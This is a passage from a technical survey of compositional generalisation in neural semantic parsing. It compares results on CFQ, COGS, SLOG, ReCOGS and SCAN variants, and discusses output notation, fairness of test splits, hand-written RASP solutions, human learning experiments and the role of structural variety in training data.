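Keysers and colleagues found that the gains from extra training data levelled off at around 80,000 questions on CFQ. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ, studied the effect of scale with datasets of up to 9.9 million questions. They skipped the step that checks questions against Freebase because it was too slow at this size. All their experiments used a Transformer of fixed size and a fixed number of training steps.

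A compound divergence of only 0.2 produced error rates about ten times those of a random split, even with the largest training set of nearly 900,000 questions. Errors on the divergent splits were still falling at that size, while errors on random splits had levelled off, so more data does slowly help with new combinations.

Tsarkov and colleagues also enlarged the grammar from 412 rules to as many as 799. On random splits, the error rate of the largest rule set levelled off at roughly three times that of the smallest, and extra data did not close the gap. The kind of rule mattered more than the number. Adding 15 grammar rules for new constructions raised errors more than adding 187 rules for new words and phrases, even though the new vocabulary makes many more questions possible. The plateaus may partly reflect the fixed training budget, as Tsarkov and colleagues acknowledge, so a larger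 network might not plateau so soon.

They also tried adding questions from a larger grammar to the training data while testing only on questions from the smallest grammar. With 10,000 training questions from the smallest grammar, the extra questions reduced errors. With 100,000, adding too many increased errors because the training data became less like the test set. Giving the smallest grammar's questions at least half the weight in training mostly removed the harm, but the benefits remained limited.

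### Simpler queries and built-in structure

The largest early improvement came from changing the network's output. In *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations*, Herzig, Shaw and colleagues (2021) trained T5 to produce a shorter notation, which a program converts back to SPARQL. The notation merges conditions that share a subject and a relation, so "x edited M0" and "x edited M1" become "x edited (M0, M1)". This follows the English more closely, and it raised T5-base's accuracy on the MCD splits from 34.6% to 60.8%. They also used a program to blank out the names and variables in the network's answer, and added a second network to rewrite the result. With both changes, the accuracy of a T5 with 3 billion weights rose from 49.5% to 83.8%.

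Part of the difficulty of CFQ therefore comes from the way SPARQL spells out conjunctions. The new notation also changed the test itself, reducing the proportion of validation queries with a structure absent from training from 91.7% to 80.9%. But the notation was not enough on its own, since the two changes together added less than two points for a small T5 without pretraining.

Herzig and colleagues made a similar change to SCAN's MCD splits by putting brackets around repeated groups of actions. T5-base's accuracy rose from about 15% to 100% on two of the splits and from 10.6% to 75.3% on the third. They used a grammar to place the brackets in the training outputs, which gave the network information about each command's structure that it would otherwise have to infer.

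In *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization*, Liu, An and colleagues (2021) built Montague's homomorphism into a model called LeAR. One part of LeAR joins neighbouring words and phrases into a tree. Another assigns the phrases meanings or operations on meanings, and a program then carries out the operations to produce the query. The training data contains no trees, so LeAR learns to build them by trial and error, based on how closely its query matches the correct one.

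The table compares LeAR with general-purpose models trained on pairs of questions and queries. It includes a result from Fu and Liu, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a pretrained language model with 8 billion weights, in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

| Model | Average | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | 18.9% | 37.4% | 8.1% | 11.3% |
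| T5-11B | 40.9% | 61.4% | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 91.0% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| T5-3B with both of Herzig and colleagues' changes | 83.8% | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| LeAR | 90.9% | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% |

LeAR has the highest score and nearly equal results on the three splits, but its designers supplied much of what the other models have to learn. They listed the two operations that CFQ queries need, and they restricted the possible meanings of each phrase with a table of words and database terms that often occur together. They also assumed strict localism, which means that the operation for a phrase never depends on its surroundings. Dropping this assumption lowered the average only to 87.9%, so it doesn't explain LeAR's success.

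Llama reached 81.1% without such machinery, and Fu and Liu raised this to 83.9% with reinforcement learning. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023) describes specially designed prompts as extremely effective on CFQ. For pretrained models, though, compound divergence compares the test questions only with the fine-tuning data, so it cannot show how many of the "new" combinations already appeared in the pretraining data.

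## COGS and SLOG: from English sentences to logical forms

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical forms. It has a separate test for each of 21 kinds of generalisation that English speakers make. For example, someone who has only heard "hedgehog" as the subject of a sentence can also understand it as an object. Separate tests show which constructions are hard for a network, which compound divergence can't do because it describes a whole split with one number.

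### Reading a logical form

A PCFG generates the sentences from 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Each sentence pattern has a probability of about 5%, except those with an embedded clause, which have about 8% to match their share of real English. According to an earlier analysis of five collections of English text, the sentence types in this grammar account for 70–80% of naturally occurring sentences.

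Each sentence has exactly one logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", it is

∗cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x₁ belongs to "hedgehog", x₂ to "ate" and x₄ to "cake".

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∗cake(x₄) | x₄ is the cake (the asterisk stands for "the") |
| hedgehog(x₁) | x₁ is a hedgehog |
| eat.agent(x₂, x₁) | x₂ is an eating event, and its agent, the one who eats, is x₁ |
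| eat.theme(x₂, x₄) | the theme of x₂, the thing eaten, is x₄ |

Parts with an asterisk come first, followed by a semicolon. AND joins the other parts. Names have no number, so "Noah ate" becomes eat.agent(x₁, Noah). With this numbering, the network doesn't have to generate its own labels, but adding a word at the start of a sentence changes every number in the output.

### Twenty-one tests and one training set

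Kim and Linzen sampled 30,000 sentences and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for an ordinary test set. They added the meanings of 140 single words and 15 "exposure examples", for a total of 24,155 training examples. An exposure example is the only training example of a word that a test case depends on. "Hedgehog", for instance, appears in one training sentence, as its subject. The generalisation set has 1,000 items for each of the 21 cases, and a single network has to handle them all.

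| New at test | Cases | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word's grammatical role | 9 | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| A verb's construction | 6 | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| A noun's part in the event | 3 | The cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |
| A modified subject | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
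| Deeper nesting | 2 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

The first three rows cover the 18 cases of lexical generalisation. Some cases place a noun in a new role inside an embedded clause, which Hadley's 1994 definition of strong systematicity requires. The other three cases test structural generalisation. Two of these test nesting depth, one with prepositional phrases, as in the table, and the other with clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training sentences have depths of 0 to 2, and test sentences have depths of 3 to 12.

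### What the first networks could do

Kim and Linzen trained three networks five times each, without pretraining. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Network | Ordinary test set | Generalisation, 1 exposure | Generalisation, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% (±6) | 63% |
| LSTM, reading left to right | 99% | 32% (±6) | 54% |
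| LSTM, reading in both directions | 99% | 16% (±8) | 50% |

The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. With a variation of 6 to 8 points, the small gap between the first two networks is meaningless.

Accuracy on the lexical cases ranged widely. The Transformer got 99% of the new passives right but 0% of the sentences with "Paula", a name that appeared in training only in isolation, like SCAN's "jump". When a word seen in training only as an object was tested as a subject, accuracy was 87% for a common noun and 45% for a name, although names have simpler logical forms. Kim and Linzen compare this to the gap between "turn left" and "jump" in SCAN, where a small formal difference also had a large effect.

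On the structural cases, accuracy was zero or nearly zero. The only successes were on prepositional phrases at depth 3, the shallowest new depth. In 90.3% of the depth errors, the output ended too early. Only 0.5% had the right structure but the wrong numbers, so unfamiliar numbers were not the main obstacle. Length was a larger obstacle, at least for the Transformer, which got only 13% of the ordinary test items with more than 95 output tokens right. The left-to-right LSTM got 68% of those items right but only 2% of the deeper prepositional phrases, so length explains less of its failure.

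The variant with 100 exposures replaced each exposure example with 100 different sentences. All three networks improved, but only on lexical cases. Kim and Linzen cite an experiment in which children just under three could use an invented verb in the passive after hearing eight different uses of the construction, far fewer than the 100 examples given to the networks.

### Sequence-to-sequence models and compositional parsers

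The 18 lexical cases make up 86% of the test items, so a network can score 86% overall without any structural generalisation. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, argued that scores on COGS had improved in roughly this way. Csordás and colleagues' retuned Transformer scored 81% overall and a network trained with meta-learning scored 75%, but both scored zero on all three structural cases. Yao and Koller found nearly the same pattern when they fine-tuned T5 and BART, another pretrained Transformer.

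They contrasted these models with parsers that build meanings by explicit composition. One was LeAR, which had also done well on CFQ. Another was the AM parser, which Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) adapted to COGS in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*. The AM parser treats a logical form as a graph, with nodes for things and events and labelled links for roles. A neural network chooses a graph fragment for each word and predicts a tree linking the words. The fragment for "ate", for example, has empty slots for an agent and a theme. A fixed procedure then follows the tree and combines the fragments with two operations. "Apply" puts one fragment into another's slot, and "Modify" attaches a modifier such as "on the plate", so deeper nesting only requires more uses of these operations.

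| Model | Modified subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper prepositional phrases | Lexical cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0% | 0% | 12% | 91% | 79% |
| T5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 97% | 83% |
| LeAR | 93% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| AM parser | 78% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

The AM parser had two advantages here: 100 exposures and word vectors from BERT, a Transformer pretrained on English text. With one exposure, its overall accuracy fell to 78%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, but it still averaged 90% on the structural cases. Most of the additional errors were wrong words in correct structures, such as "Emma" for "Charlie". With one exposure and no BERT, it averaged 75% on the structural cases, so neither advantage explains the gap.

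Weißenhorn and colleagues also had to give the parser information about the distance between words. COGS always attaches a prepositional phrase to the noun just before it, and the parser did not reliably learn this convention without this information. Adding it raised the parser's accuracy on more deeply nested prepositional phrases from 41% to 99%.

Yao and Koller examined several other explanations for the failure of BART and T5. Length cannot fully explain it, because sentences with modified subjects are no longer than the training sentences. The logical forms cannot fully explain it either, because both models also failed when they had to write a syntax tree or label each word's part of speech.

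The part-of-speech result is surprising because a program that gave each word its most frequent label got 92% to 100% of the structural items right, while BART got 0% to 19%. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 began with the labels for a determiner, a noun and a verb, although the third word, "on", is a preposition. Giving each word its most frequent label requires no composition, so part of the problem seems to be that these models fall back on familiar output sequences.

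Yao and Koller reached a similar diagnosis by training small classifiers to recover phrases and semantic roles from the vectors of BART's encoder. Classifiers whose training data included the new structures got between 80% and 92% of the structural items entirely right. The encoder therefore preserves the information, and Yao and Koller conclude that the decoder fails to use it. But classifiers trained only on the original data scored between 0% and 27%, so a learner also needs the right examples or biases to find that information. Giving BART the correct syntax tree as input barely helped.

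T5 did much better when it answered questions about COGS sentences in English, scoring at least 95% on each structural case. These answers are stretches of the original sentence, and simple rules such as "the subject is everything before the verb" are enough to find them. On harder questions, where only grammatical agreement shows which words belong together, T5 scored 16% and 22%.

These experiments support the claim for the models tested, but Yao and Koller acknowledge that testing a finite set of models cannot prove it for the whole class. Later work traced much of the near-zero score on modified subjects to details of COGS, discussed in the next section. With additional training examples from an automatically learned grammar, the sequence-to-sequence model T5 scored 100% on all three structural cases, though it generalised only to depths that those examples included.

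### SLOG: more structures

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS to 17 structural cases, three from COGS and 14 new, again with 1,000 test items each. Many involve a gap, a position that a phrase has moved out of. In "What did Emma see?", "what" is the object of "see" but has moved to the front, leaving a gap after the verb. The 32,755 training examples include simple questions like this one and relative clauses attached to objects, as in "Emma saw the dog that Max held". The test has relative clauses attached to subjects, as in "The dog that Max saw ran", and questions whose gap is in a second clause, such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?".

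SLOG also separates depth from length better than COGS does. Training covers depths 0 to 2 and 4, so the test can include depth 3 as well as depths 5 to 12. SLOG adds centre embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another, as in "the cat that the dog that Max liked chased". A Transformer trained from scratch scored zero on centre embedding at depth 3, although it had trained on depths 2 and 4. None of the Transformers got any of the deeper items right when the output was longer than any in training. When the output was within the training lengths, T5 scored only 37% on prepositional phrases and 18% on clauses.

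Overall, the Transformer trained from scratch scored 27.1%, LLaMA (a forerunner of Llama 3.1) 40.1%, T5 40.6% and the AM parser 70.8%. Li and colleagues ignored differences in the order of the parts and the numbering of the variables. Counting those differences as errors would have lowered T5's score to 23.4%.

Changing the notation had an even larger effect. In a version without numbered variables, where "A cat slept" becomes sleep(agent=cat), T5 scored 72.7%. Its accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases rose from 0.8% to 73.2%. Li and colleagues advise against comparing scores across the two notations, because the simpler one cannot distinguish a cat that wanted to sleep from a cat that wanted another cat to sleep. Even so, such a large improvement suggests that part of T5's difficulty is writing the original logical forms. The Transformer trained from scratch gained almost nothing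 from the simpler notation, as with Herzig and colleagues' simplified queries for CFQ.

The AM parser handled nesting almost perfectly but scored zero on two kinds of gap. It failed on questions with a gap in another clause because they need trees with crossing links, which the version used here cannot build. A version that allows crossing links scored 36% on these questions but did worse on most other cases. LeAR's trees have the same restriction, so Li and colleagues expect it to have similar trouble. The parser also failed on relative clauses such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", which need graph fragments that are rare in training.

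### The 2026 systems

Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, tried to build a system that learns the combining step as well. It uses types from combinatory categorial grammar, which specify what a word combines with and on which side. An intransitive verb has the type S\NP, because it needs a noun phrase (NP) on its left to form a sentence (S). A transitive verb has the type (S\NP)/NP, because it first needs another noun phrase on its right.

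BERT, with its weights fixed, converts each word into a vector. The system drops articles and auxiliary verbs and replaces each remaining vector with one of 32 learned codes, which removes most of what the vector contained about the rest of the sentence. A neural cellular automaton then updates all positions together, up to 60 times. Each update applies the same learned rule at every position and uses only that position and its two neighbours, so information moves at most one position per update. Finally, a simple classifier assigns a type to each position.

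The system averaged 67.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. It scored 100% on nine cases in every run, including all six depth cases, and scored 100% on two more in nine of the ten runs. It scored zero on subjects modified by prepositional phrases and on three kinds of question, and 4.7% on subjects modified by relative clauses. It scored 41.4% on questions containing modified nouns because it got all 414 questions about subjects or with passive verbs right and all 586 about the objects of active verbs wrong.

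Wei attributes the failures to a training set that lacks both modifiers to the left of the main verb and questions about objects. The second explanation is doubtful because Wei states that the training set contains no questions, while Li and colleagues describe it as including object questions such as "What did Emma see?". Wei's account of the 4.7% is also unconvincing. Wei argues that the relative clause does not modify the main subject in the successful items, but it clearly does in the example given, "The girl that the duck broke hoped that a cake was burned".

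Three months later, in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) replaced the automaton with a conventional parser and 37 hand-written rules for merging types, so the network only had to assign a type to each word. The table compares both systems with earlier ones on some of the harder cases. DeBERTa is a larger pretrained encoder that Wei used in place of BERT.

| Case | T5 | AM parser | Learned updates | Fixed rules, BERT | Fixed rules, DeBERTa |
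|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3% | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 64.8% |
| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| Subject with prepositional phrase | 0.8% | 57.6% | 0% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Subject with relative clause | 0.2% | 55.8% | 4.7% | 61.9% | 52.0% |
| "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 0.4% | 41.4% | 0% | 71.4% | 99.7% |
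| Questions into another clause | 24.9% | 0% | 0% | 48.4% | 84.7% |
| All 17 cases | 40.6% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 75.9% | 90.7% |

Wei attributes the improvement over the AM parser to tracking direction, because the AM parser's operations do not record which side an argument or modifier is on. With BERT, the fixed rules scored an average of 29.9 points higher than the AM parser on the five cases that move a modifier or a gap, but 31.9 points lower on the six depth cases, mostly because of nested clauses, where accuracy varied enormously between runs. The two parsers also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of direction. In a closer comparison, between Wei's own two systems, the hand-written rules raised accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases from 0% to 92.8%.

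All these parsers combine learned choices with knowledge from their designers:

| System | Supplied by the designers | Learnt from the data |
|---|---|---|
| LeAR | a list of operations on meanings and the possible meanings of each phrase | the tree and the operation for each phrase |
| AM parser | the graph format and the two operations | the fragment for each word and the tree |
| Wei's learned updates | 24 types and the merging rules behind the training targets | the codes and the update rule |
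| Wei's fixed rules | 26 types and 37 merging rules | the type of each word |

The phrase "without hand-written rules" therefore needs qualifying. The automaton learns its own updates, but it was trained to produce types that a conventional parser computed using hand-written merging rules, and a similar program converts its answers into logical forms.

*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trains T5 on artificial syntactic transformations before fine-tuning and leaves the architecture unchanged. With SLOG's simpler notation, two versions of this method improved on T5 by 8 and 14 points on centre embedding at depth 5 or more. T5 had scored about 8% on this category in Li and colleagues' experiments.

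## Why Transformers failed on one COGS construction

Of the three structural cases in COGS, sequence-to-sequence models have done worst on modified subjects. The training set includes sentences where a prepositional phrase modifies the object, such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate", while the test set includes sentences where one modifies the subject, such as "The cake on the table burned". *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) collected nine earlier results for this case, all of them 0%, including three from pretrained versions of BART and T5.

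The test sentence contains no new words and is shorter than the training sentence. The logical forms show what is new:

| Sentence | Logical form |
|---|---|
| Noah ate the cake on the plate | ∗cake(x₃); ∗plate(x₆); eat.agent(x₁, Noah) AND eat.theme(x₁, x₃) AND cake.nmod.on(x₃, x₆) |
| The cake on the table burned | ∗cake(x₁); ∗table(x₄); cake.nmod.on(x₁, x₄) AND burn.theme(x₅, x₁) |

The label "nmod" marks a noun modifier. In training, the modifier always comes after the verb's parts and its variables have fairly high numbers, because objects follow verbs. In the test, it comes before the verb's parts and starts with x₁.

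Researchers have variously blamed the architecture, an unfair test, the output format and a lack of variety in the training data. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence is strongest for the last two.

### A hand-written program for Transformers

The claim that structural generalisation is hard for Transformers could mean that no weights would give the right outputs, or only that training does not find weights that do. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, argues against the first reading by writing a solution by hand in the language RASP. RASP's operations correspond to those of a Transformer, such as attending to all positions that meet some condition. Since RASP programs can be converted into Transformer weights, a working program shows that suitable weights exist, at least up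 to some maximum length.

The program first tags each word with its possible parts of speech. It then compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb and another noun phrase, and writes the logical form one token at a time. An extra rule makes it ignore any noun that follows a preposition when it looks for a verb's agent, theme or recipient. In "The cake on the table burned", it therefore skips "table" and finds the familiar pattern of "the cake burned". Bruns added this rule to fit the training sentences, where the modified nouns are objects.

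The program got 92.2% of the modified subjects right and 100% of every other generalisation case, including deeper nesting. It used a variant of COGS with tidier notation, described below. Transformers trained on the same variant averaged 19.7% on modified subjects. Networks with three and four layers did no better, averaging 16.2% and 19.3%.

The program also helped to explain the trained networks' errors. Without the rule for prepositional phrases, it would sometimes take the noun nearest the verb as the agent. In "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", that would be the house instead of the baby. Bruns examined the trained networks' incorrect outputs for sentences with one verb and an agent before it, leaving out the many outputs with more than one wrong part. The agent was the wrong part in 765 of the remaining 767 outputs, and in 740 of those the network had chosen the nearest noun.

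If the networks had simply failed to learn to skip nouns after prepositions, they should also fail when a prepositional phrase appears in other new positions. Bruns tested this by moving the phrase from the thing given to the person receiving it, as in "Emma gave the friend in the house a cake". Accuracy averaged 13%. Adding such sentences to the training data, so that the networks saw modified nouns in two positions, did not significantly improve accuracy on modified subjects, which was then 22%.

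These results refute the claim that Transformers cannot represent a solution, but the low scores of the trained networks support the weaker claim that Transformers rarely learn one. Similarly, in the lookup-table experiments, a compositional solution existed but few networks learned it. The program also had the advantage of being given the word categories, and Bruns did not work out how many layers an equivalent Transformer would need.

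The program handles nesting perfectly up to depth 12, the deepest in the test set, without building a tree or applying a recursive rule. A high score on COGS would therefore not prove that a network represents sentences as trees.

### Fair and unfair training sets

Wu and colleagues point out that a learner who encounters modified nouns only as objects could reasonably conclude that they occur only there. Natural languages often treat subjects and objects differently, and people presumably learn some of these differences from what they never hear. On this view, the network outputs scored as wrong may reflect a legitimate inference from the data.

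The objection draws on a formal definition of fairness from *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a task as a tree with a function at each branching point. A simple learner receives the tree and, for each training example, the correct value at every point. It records each function's inputs and output in a table. A training set is fair if this learner can then solve the whole task. This is possible if each function has received each of its possible inputs at least once during training.

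Their example uses statements of the form "A implies B", where A is true or false and B is a truth value with either "not" or a dummy operator in front of it. The dummy operator changes nothing. There are eight such statements, and four of them make a fair training set:

- true implies not false
- true implies dummy false
- false implies not true
- false implies dummy true

"Implies" receives all four pairs of truth values in this training set, and the two operators each receive both values. The learner has never seen "true implies not true", but it can work out the answer because it knows that "not true" is false and that "true implies false" is false. The "dong twice" split of the bell language is unfair by this standard, because "twice" never receives a low note in training.

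A fair test can still be difficult. Geiger and colleagues built fair datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and standard networks failed on them. Only networks designed for the task scored highly, and even they made some errors.

In COGS, the function that joins a subject to a verb phrase never receives a modified noun in training. Moisio and colleagues conclude that this case and the two cases of deeper nesting are unfair by the definition. They read the definition as allowing new nouns in familiar positions, because all simple noun phrases have logical forms of the same shape. But a table that listed each noun separately would fail on a new noun too. Whether a test is fair therefore depends on which inputs one treats as alike, and working that out is a large part of the learner's task in COGS.

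Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts went further in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks* (2025) and argued that the modified-subject test is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine the answer. According to Moisio and colleagues, they supported this with three findings:

- Lexical generalisation becomes harder if the test word no longer resembles other words of its class in the way the training data use it.
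- The structural case becomes easier if the training data include some of the test items.
- Pretrained language models, which have already met modified subjects, handle the test items without trouble.

Moisio and colleagues reply that these findings show only that the structural cases in COGS are harder than the lexical ones. This seems right, since all three findings are about how hard the test is for various learners. The last one is also hard to reconcile with the 0% that T5 and BART scored in Yao and Koller's experiments, because the pretraining data for both models must have contained many modified subjects.

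Moisio and colleagues also find an ambiguity in the original definition. Geiger and colleagues introduce their condition as sufficient for fairness but later call it a minimal requirement. If it is only sufficient, a test that violates it might still be fair.

Another reply comes from experiments with people. Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, taught English speakers a language of eight invented words for describing videos of moving shapes. The verb came first, and the only adjective followed its noun. In the 20 training examples, the adjective modified only grammatical objects. The participants then had to describe scenes in which it applied to the subject.

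In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". The people who had learnt the training examples perfectly put the adjective on the subject in 88% of the new cases. They might have been copying English, which allows "the blue star" anywhere in a sentence. So in the second experiment, the adjective meant that a collision had cracked the shape. English cannot express this with an adjective on the subject, since "the man wiped the table exhausted" cannot mean that the wiping exhausted him. The rate fell to 68%, still well above the 50% the researchers took as chance. Of the 55 successful learners, 27 generalised fully and only seven never used the adjective with a subject.

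Kim and Smolensky agree that the training data fit more than one rule, but they regard this as the purpose of the test. Ambiguous data show which rule a learner prefers, and people mostly prefer the one that COGS counts as correct. The evidence about people has some gaps. Only 38% of participants in the first experiment and 49% in the second learnt the training examples perfectly, and the experiments used adjectives because prepositional phrases had proved too hard to teach. The participants also knew a language in which most noun phrases can be either subjects or objects.

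The experiments therefore justify using COGS to test whether a network shares a human preference. They do not show that a network starting from random weights should have that preference, and a score of 0% does not mean that the training data ruled out the network's generalisation.

### Variable numbers and word order

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the logical forms. For a modified subject, the modifier has to come immediately after the last semicolon, and none of their networks' outputs followed this pattern. The first number in a modifier was also always one that the networks had seen in that position in training. Consistently renumbering the variables or reordering the parts would not change a logical form's meaning.

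To weaken these patterns, the researchers moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences with a prepositional phrase, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended", so a modified noun could now have a low number. This raised the Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 18.6%. Adding one to three filler words ("um") to shift the numbers further raised it to 20.5%. An LSTM reached 8.7% with the same changes.

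This is good evidence that the format matters. However, moving the object also puts a modified noun at the start of the sentence, where subjects usually appear, and that may account for some of the improvement.

Wu and colleagues obtained much higher scores by adding participial phrases, such as "painting the spaceship" in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to both subjects and objects in the training data. The Transformer scored 24.7% when these phrases had their own label in the logical form, and 82.7% when they shared the label "nmod" with prepositional phrases. Moisio and colleagues object that sharing the label makes "painting" just another preposition for the network. The training data then include such phrases modifying subjects, and the network only has to extend this to "in", "on" and "beside", so the 82.7% measures lexical generalisation.

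The format causes a more basic problem in the two cases of deeper nesting. Deeper sentences are longer, so their logical forms contain higher variable numbers. If 47 is the highest number in training, the network has never produced 48, and its vector for 48 is still random. Wu and colleagues solved this by joining existing training examples into longer ones and renumbering the variables, without adding deeper structures. With enough of these examples, both the LSTM and the Transformer outperformed all previously published models on deeper nesting. Bruns's Transformers, trained on a dataset that includes these examples, scored 40.2% on deeper prepositional phrases and 52.4% on deeper clauses. Wu and colleagues' Transformer had scored 8.4% and 0.4% on the original COGS.

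The joined examples provide both higher numbers and longer outputs, so they do not show which of the two was missing. Kim and Linzen found that most of the wrong outputs ended too early, which suggests length was at least part of the problem. Either way, the original scores are weak evidence of whether a network can handle deeper nesting itself.

Details of the notation also affected lexical generalisation. COGS writes each variable as three tokens: "x", an underscore and a number. Removing the "x" and the underscore raised the Transformer's accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on names that move from subject to object. In the original training data, a comma precedes "x" 44,846 times but "Emma", the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. The decoder had probably learnt to write "x" after a comma almost automatically.

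Wu and colleagues combined these changes in a new dataset, ReCOGS. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer after consistent renumbering and reordering. A Transformer scored 4.5% on the dataset's modified subjects, and an LSTM scored 13.4%. ReCOGS_pos, the variant that Bruns used, keeps the position numbers, and Transformers scored 19.7% on it. So the original numbering also helps the networks, presumably by showing which word each variable belongs to. No change of format alone raised the score of a Transformer trained from scratch much above 20% in these experiments.

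### The variety of noun phrases

Moisio and colleagues doubted that participial phrases had helped by changing the numbers and the word order. If they had, participial phrases in subjects alone should work just as well, because that is where the test items have their prepositional phrases. The researchers therefore removed them from the objects:

| Participial phrases in training | Own label | Same label as prepositional phrases |
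|---|---|---|
| In subjects and objects | 32.0% (±17.6) | 83.8% (±1.5) |
| In subjects only | 0.2% (±0.4) | 81.8% (±4.0) |

When participial phrases had their own label, they helped only if they also appeared in objects. Moisio and colleagues explain this in terms of categories. The network sees prepositional phrases only in objects, so seeing participial phrases there too lets it learn that the two kinds of modified noun are interchangeable and infer that both may be subjects. If participial phrases occur only in subjects, nothing suggests that the two kinds belong to the same category. With the shared label, the network doesn't need to learn that they are interchangeable, which is why the second column hardly changes.

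They propose that the important property is type diversity, the number of ways a grammar can build a phrase of a given category. "A cat" and "a dog" are built the same way, but "a cat on a mat" is built differently. Patel and colleagues had already shown that adding verbs to SCAN makes it easier for models to generalise to "jump". Their proposal extends this finding from words to structures.

To test the idea, Moisio and colleagues added new kinds of phrase to COGS one after another, but still used prepositional phrases only in objects. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it. The accuracies are averages over twelve runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

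| Training data | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with extra sentences | 1.7% (±1.7) |
| + participial phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% (±4.3) |
| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8% (±8.5) |
| + adjectives ("a big dog") | 26.0% (±13.7) |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% (±18.2) |
| + plurals | 69.3% (±12.7) |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% (±10.2) |
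| + two artificial kinds of phrase | 92.4% (±1.9) |

The additions also made the training set about 60% larger. As a control, the researchers enlarged the original set by the same amount, using new sentences with familiar structures. Accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%, so the amount of data does not explain the rise. The verb tenses are another control because they add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases. They raised accuracy by only four points, well within the variation between runs.

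The researchers' logical forms do not number variables by word position, and their scoring ignores the order of the parts. This should have removed much of the difficulty that Wu and colleagues had identified, yet the network's starting score was only 2.1%.

### 120 variants of SCAN

SCAN allowed a more systematic experiment, in which Moisio and colleagues tested generalisation at three levels of the grammar. At the lowest level, the network had to use "jump" in longer commands after seeing it only in isolation. At the middle level, it had to do the same with "opposite" after a single example. At the highest level, it had to use an invented command that rearranges three phrases, also after one example.

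At each level, the researchers varied the number of other items of the same type in the training data. They added up to 90 invented verbs, up to 90 invented words that work like "opposite" and up to 16 invented commands. For example, with the invented word "avaa", "walk avaa left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. The researchers used five, six and four different amounts at the three levels and combined them to make 120 training sets, nearly all about the same size. They trained 14 networks on each set.

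Accuracy was 0–3% when a type had little variety and rose to 60–90% when it had much more. The pattern was similar for all three types, so structures were no harder than words at comparable levels of diversity. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues conclude that this imbalance explains why structural generalisation had looked so much harder.

The comparison is imperfect because a single word identifies each structure in these SCAN variants. A network can treat "opposite" as one more word that controls the order of actions. A prepositional phrase has no such unique marker, and its noun can have its own modifiers.

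Variety at one level sometimes affected generalisation at another. With ten extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" rose from 3% to 14% when the researchers added 90 words like "opposite". With 90 extra verbs, the same addition lowered it from 93% to 76%. The training sets had a fixed size, so more kinds of phrase meant fewer examples of each. Unrelated variety apparently helps when a network's accuracy is low but reduces accuracy once the relevant type is already diverse.

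### Why accuracy rose with compound divergence

In these SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, and the average correlation for each of the three types was between 0.89 and 0.96. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* had found that accuracy on CFQ fell as compound divergence rose. The two results are compatible because the divergence grew for different reasons.

In the CFQ splits, higher divergence meant that more of the test combinations were rare or absent in training, so the networks had to generalise further. In the SCAN experiments, the test set stayed the same, and the divergence grew because the training set gained phrases that the test set lacked. If these phrases take up half of the training data, the share of each old combination halves, and the training and test distributions move apart even though the test items are no more novel than before. At the same time,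 the added phrases give the network more evidence about the relevant category.

Atom divergence rises for the same reason. In the SCAN experiments it too rose with accuracy, whereas the CFQ splits are designed to keep it low. The SCAN results therefore do not refute the correlation found on CFQ, which concerns different ways of splitting a single dataset.

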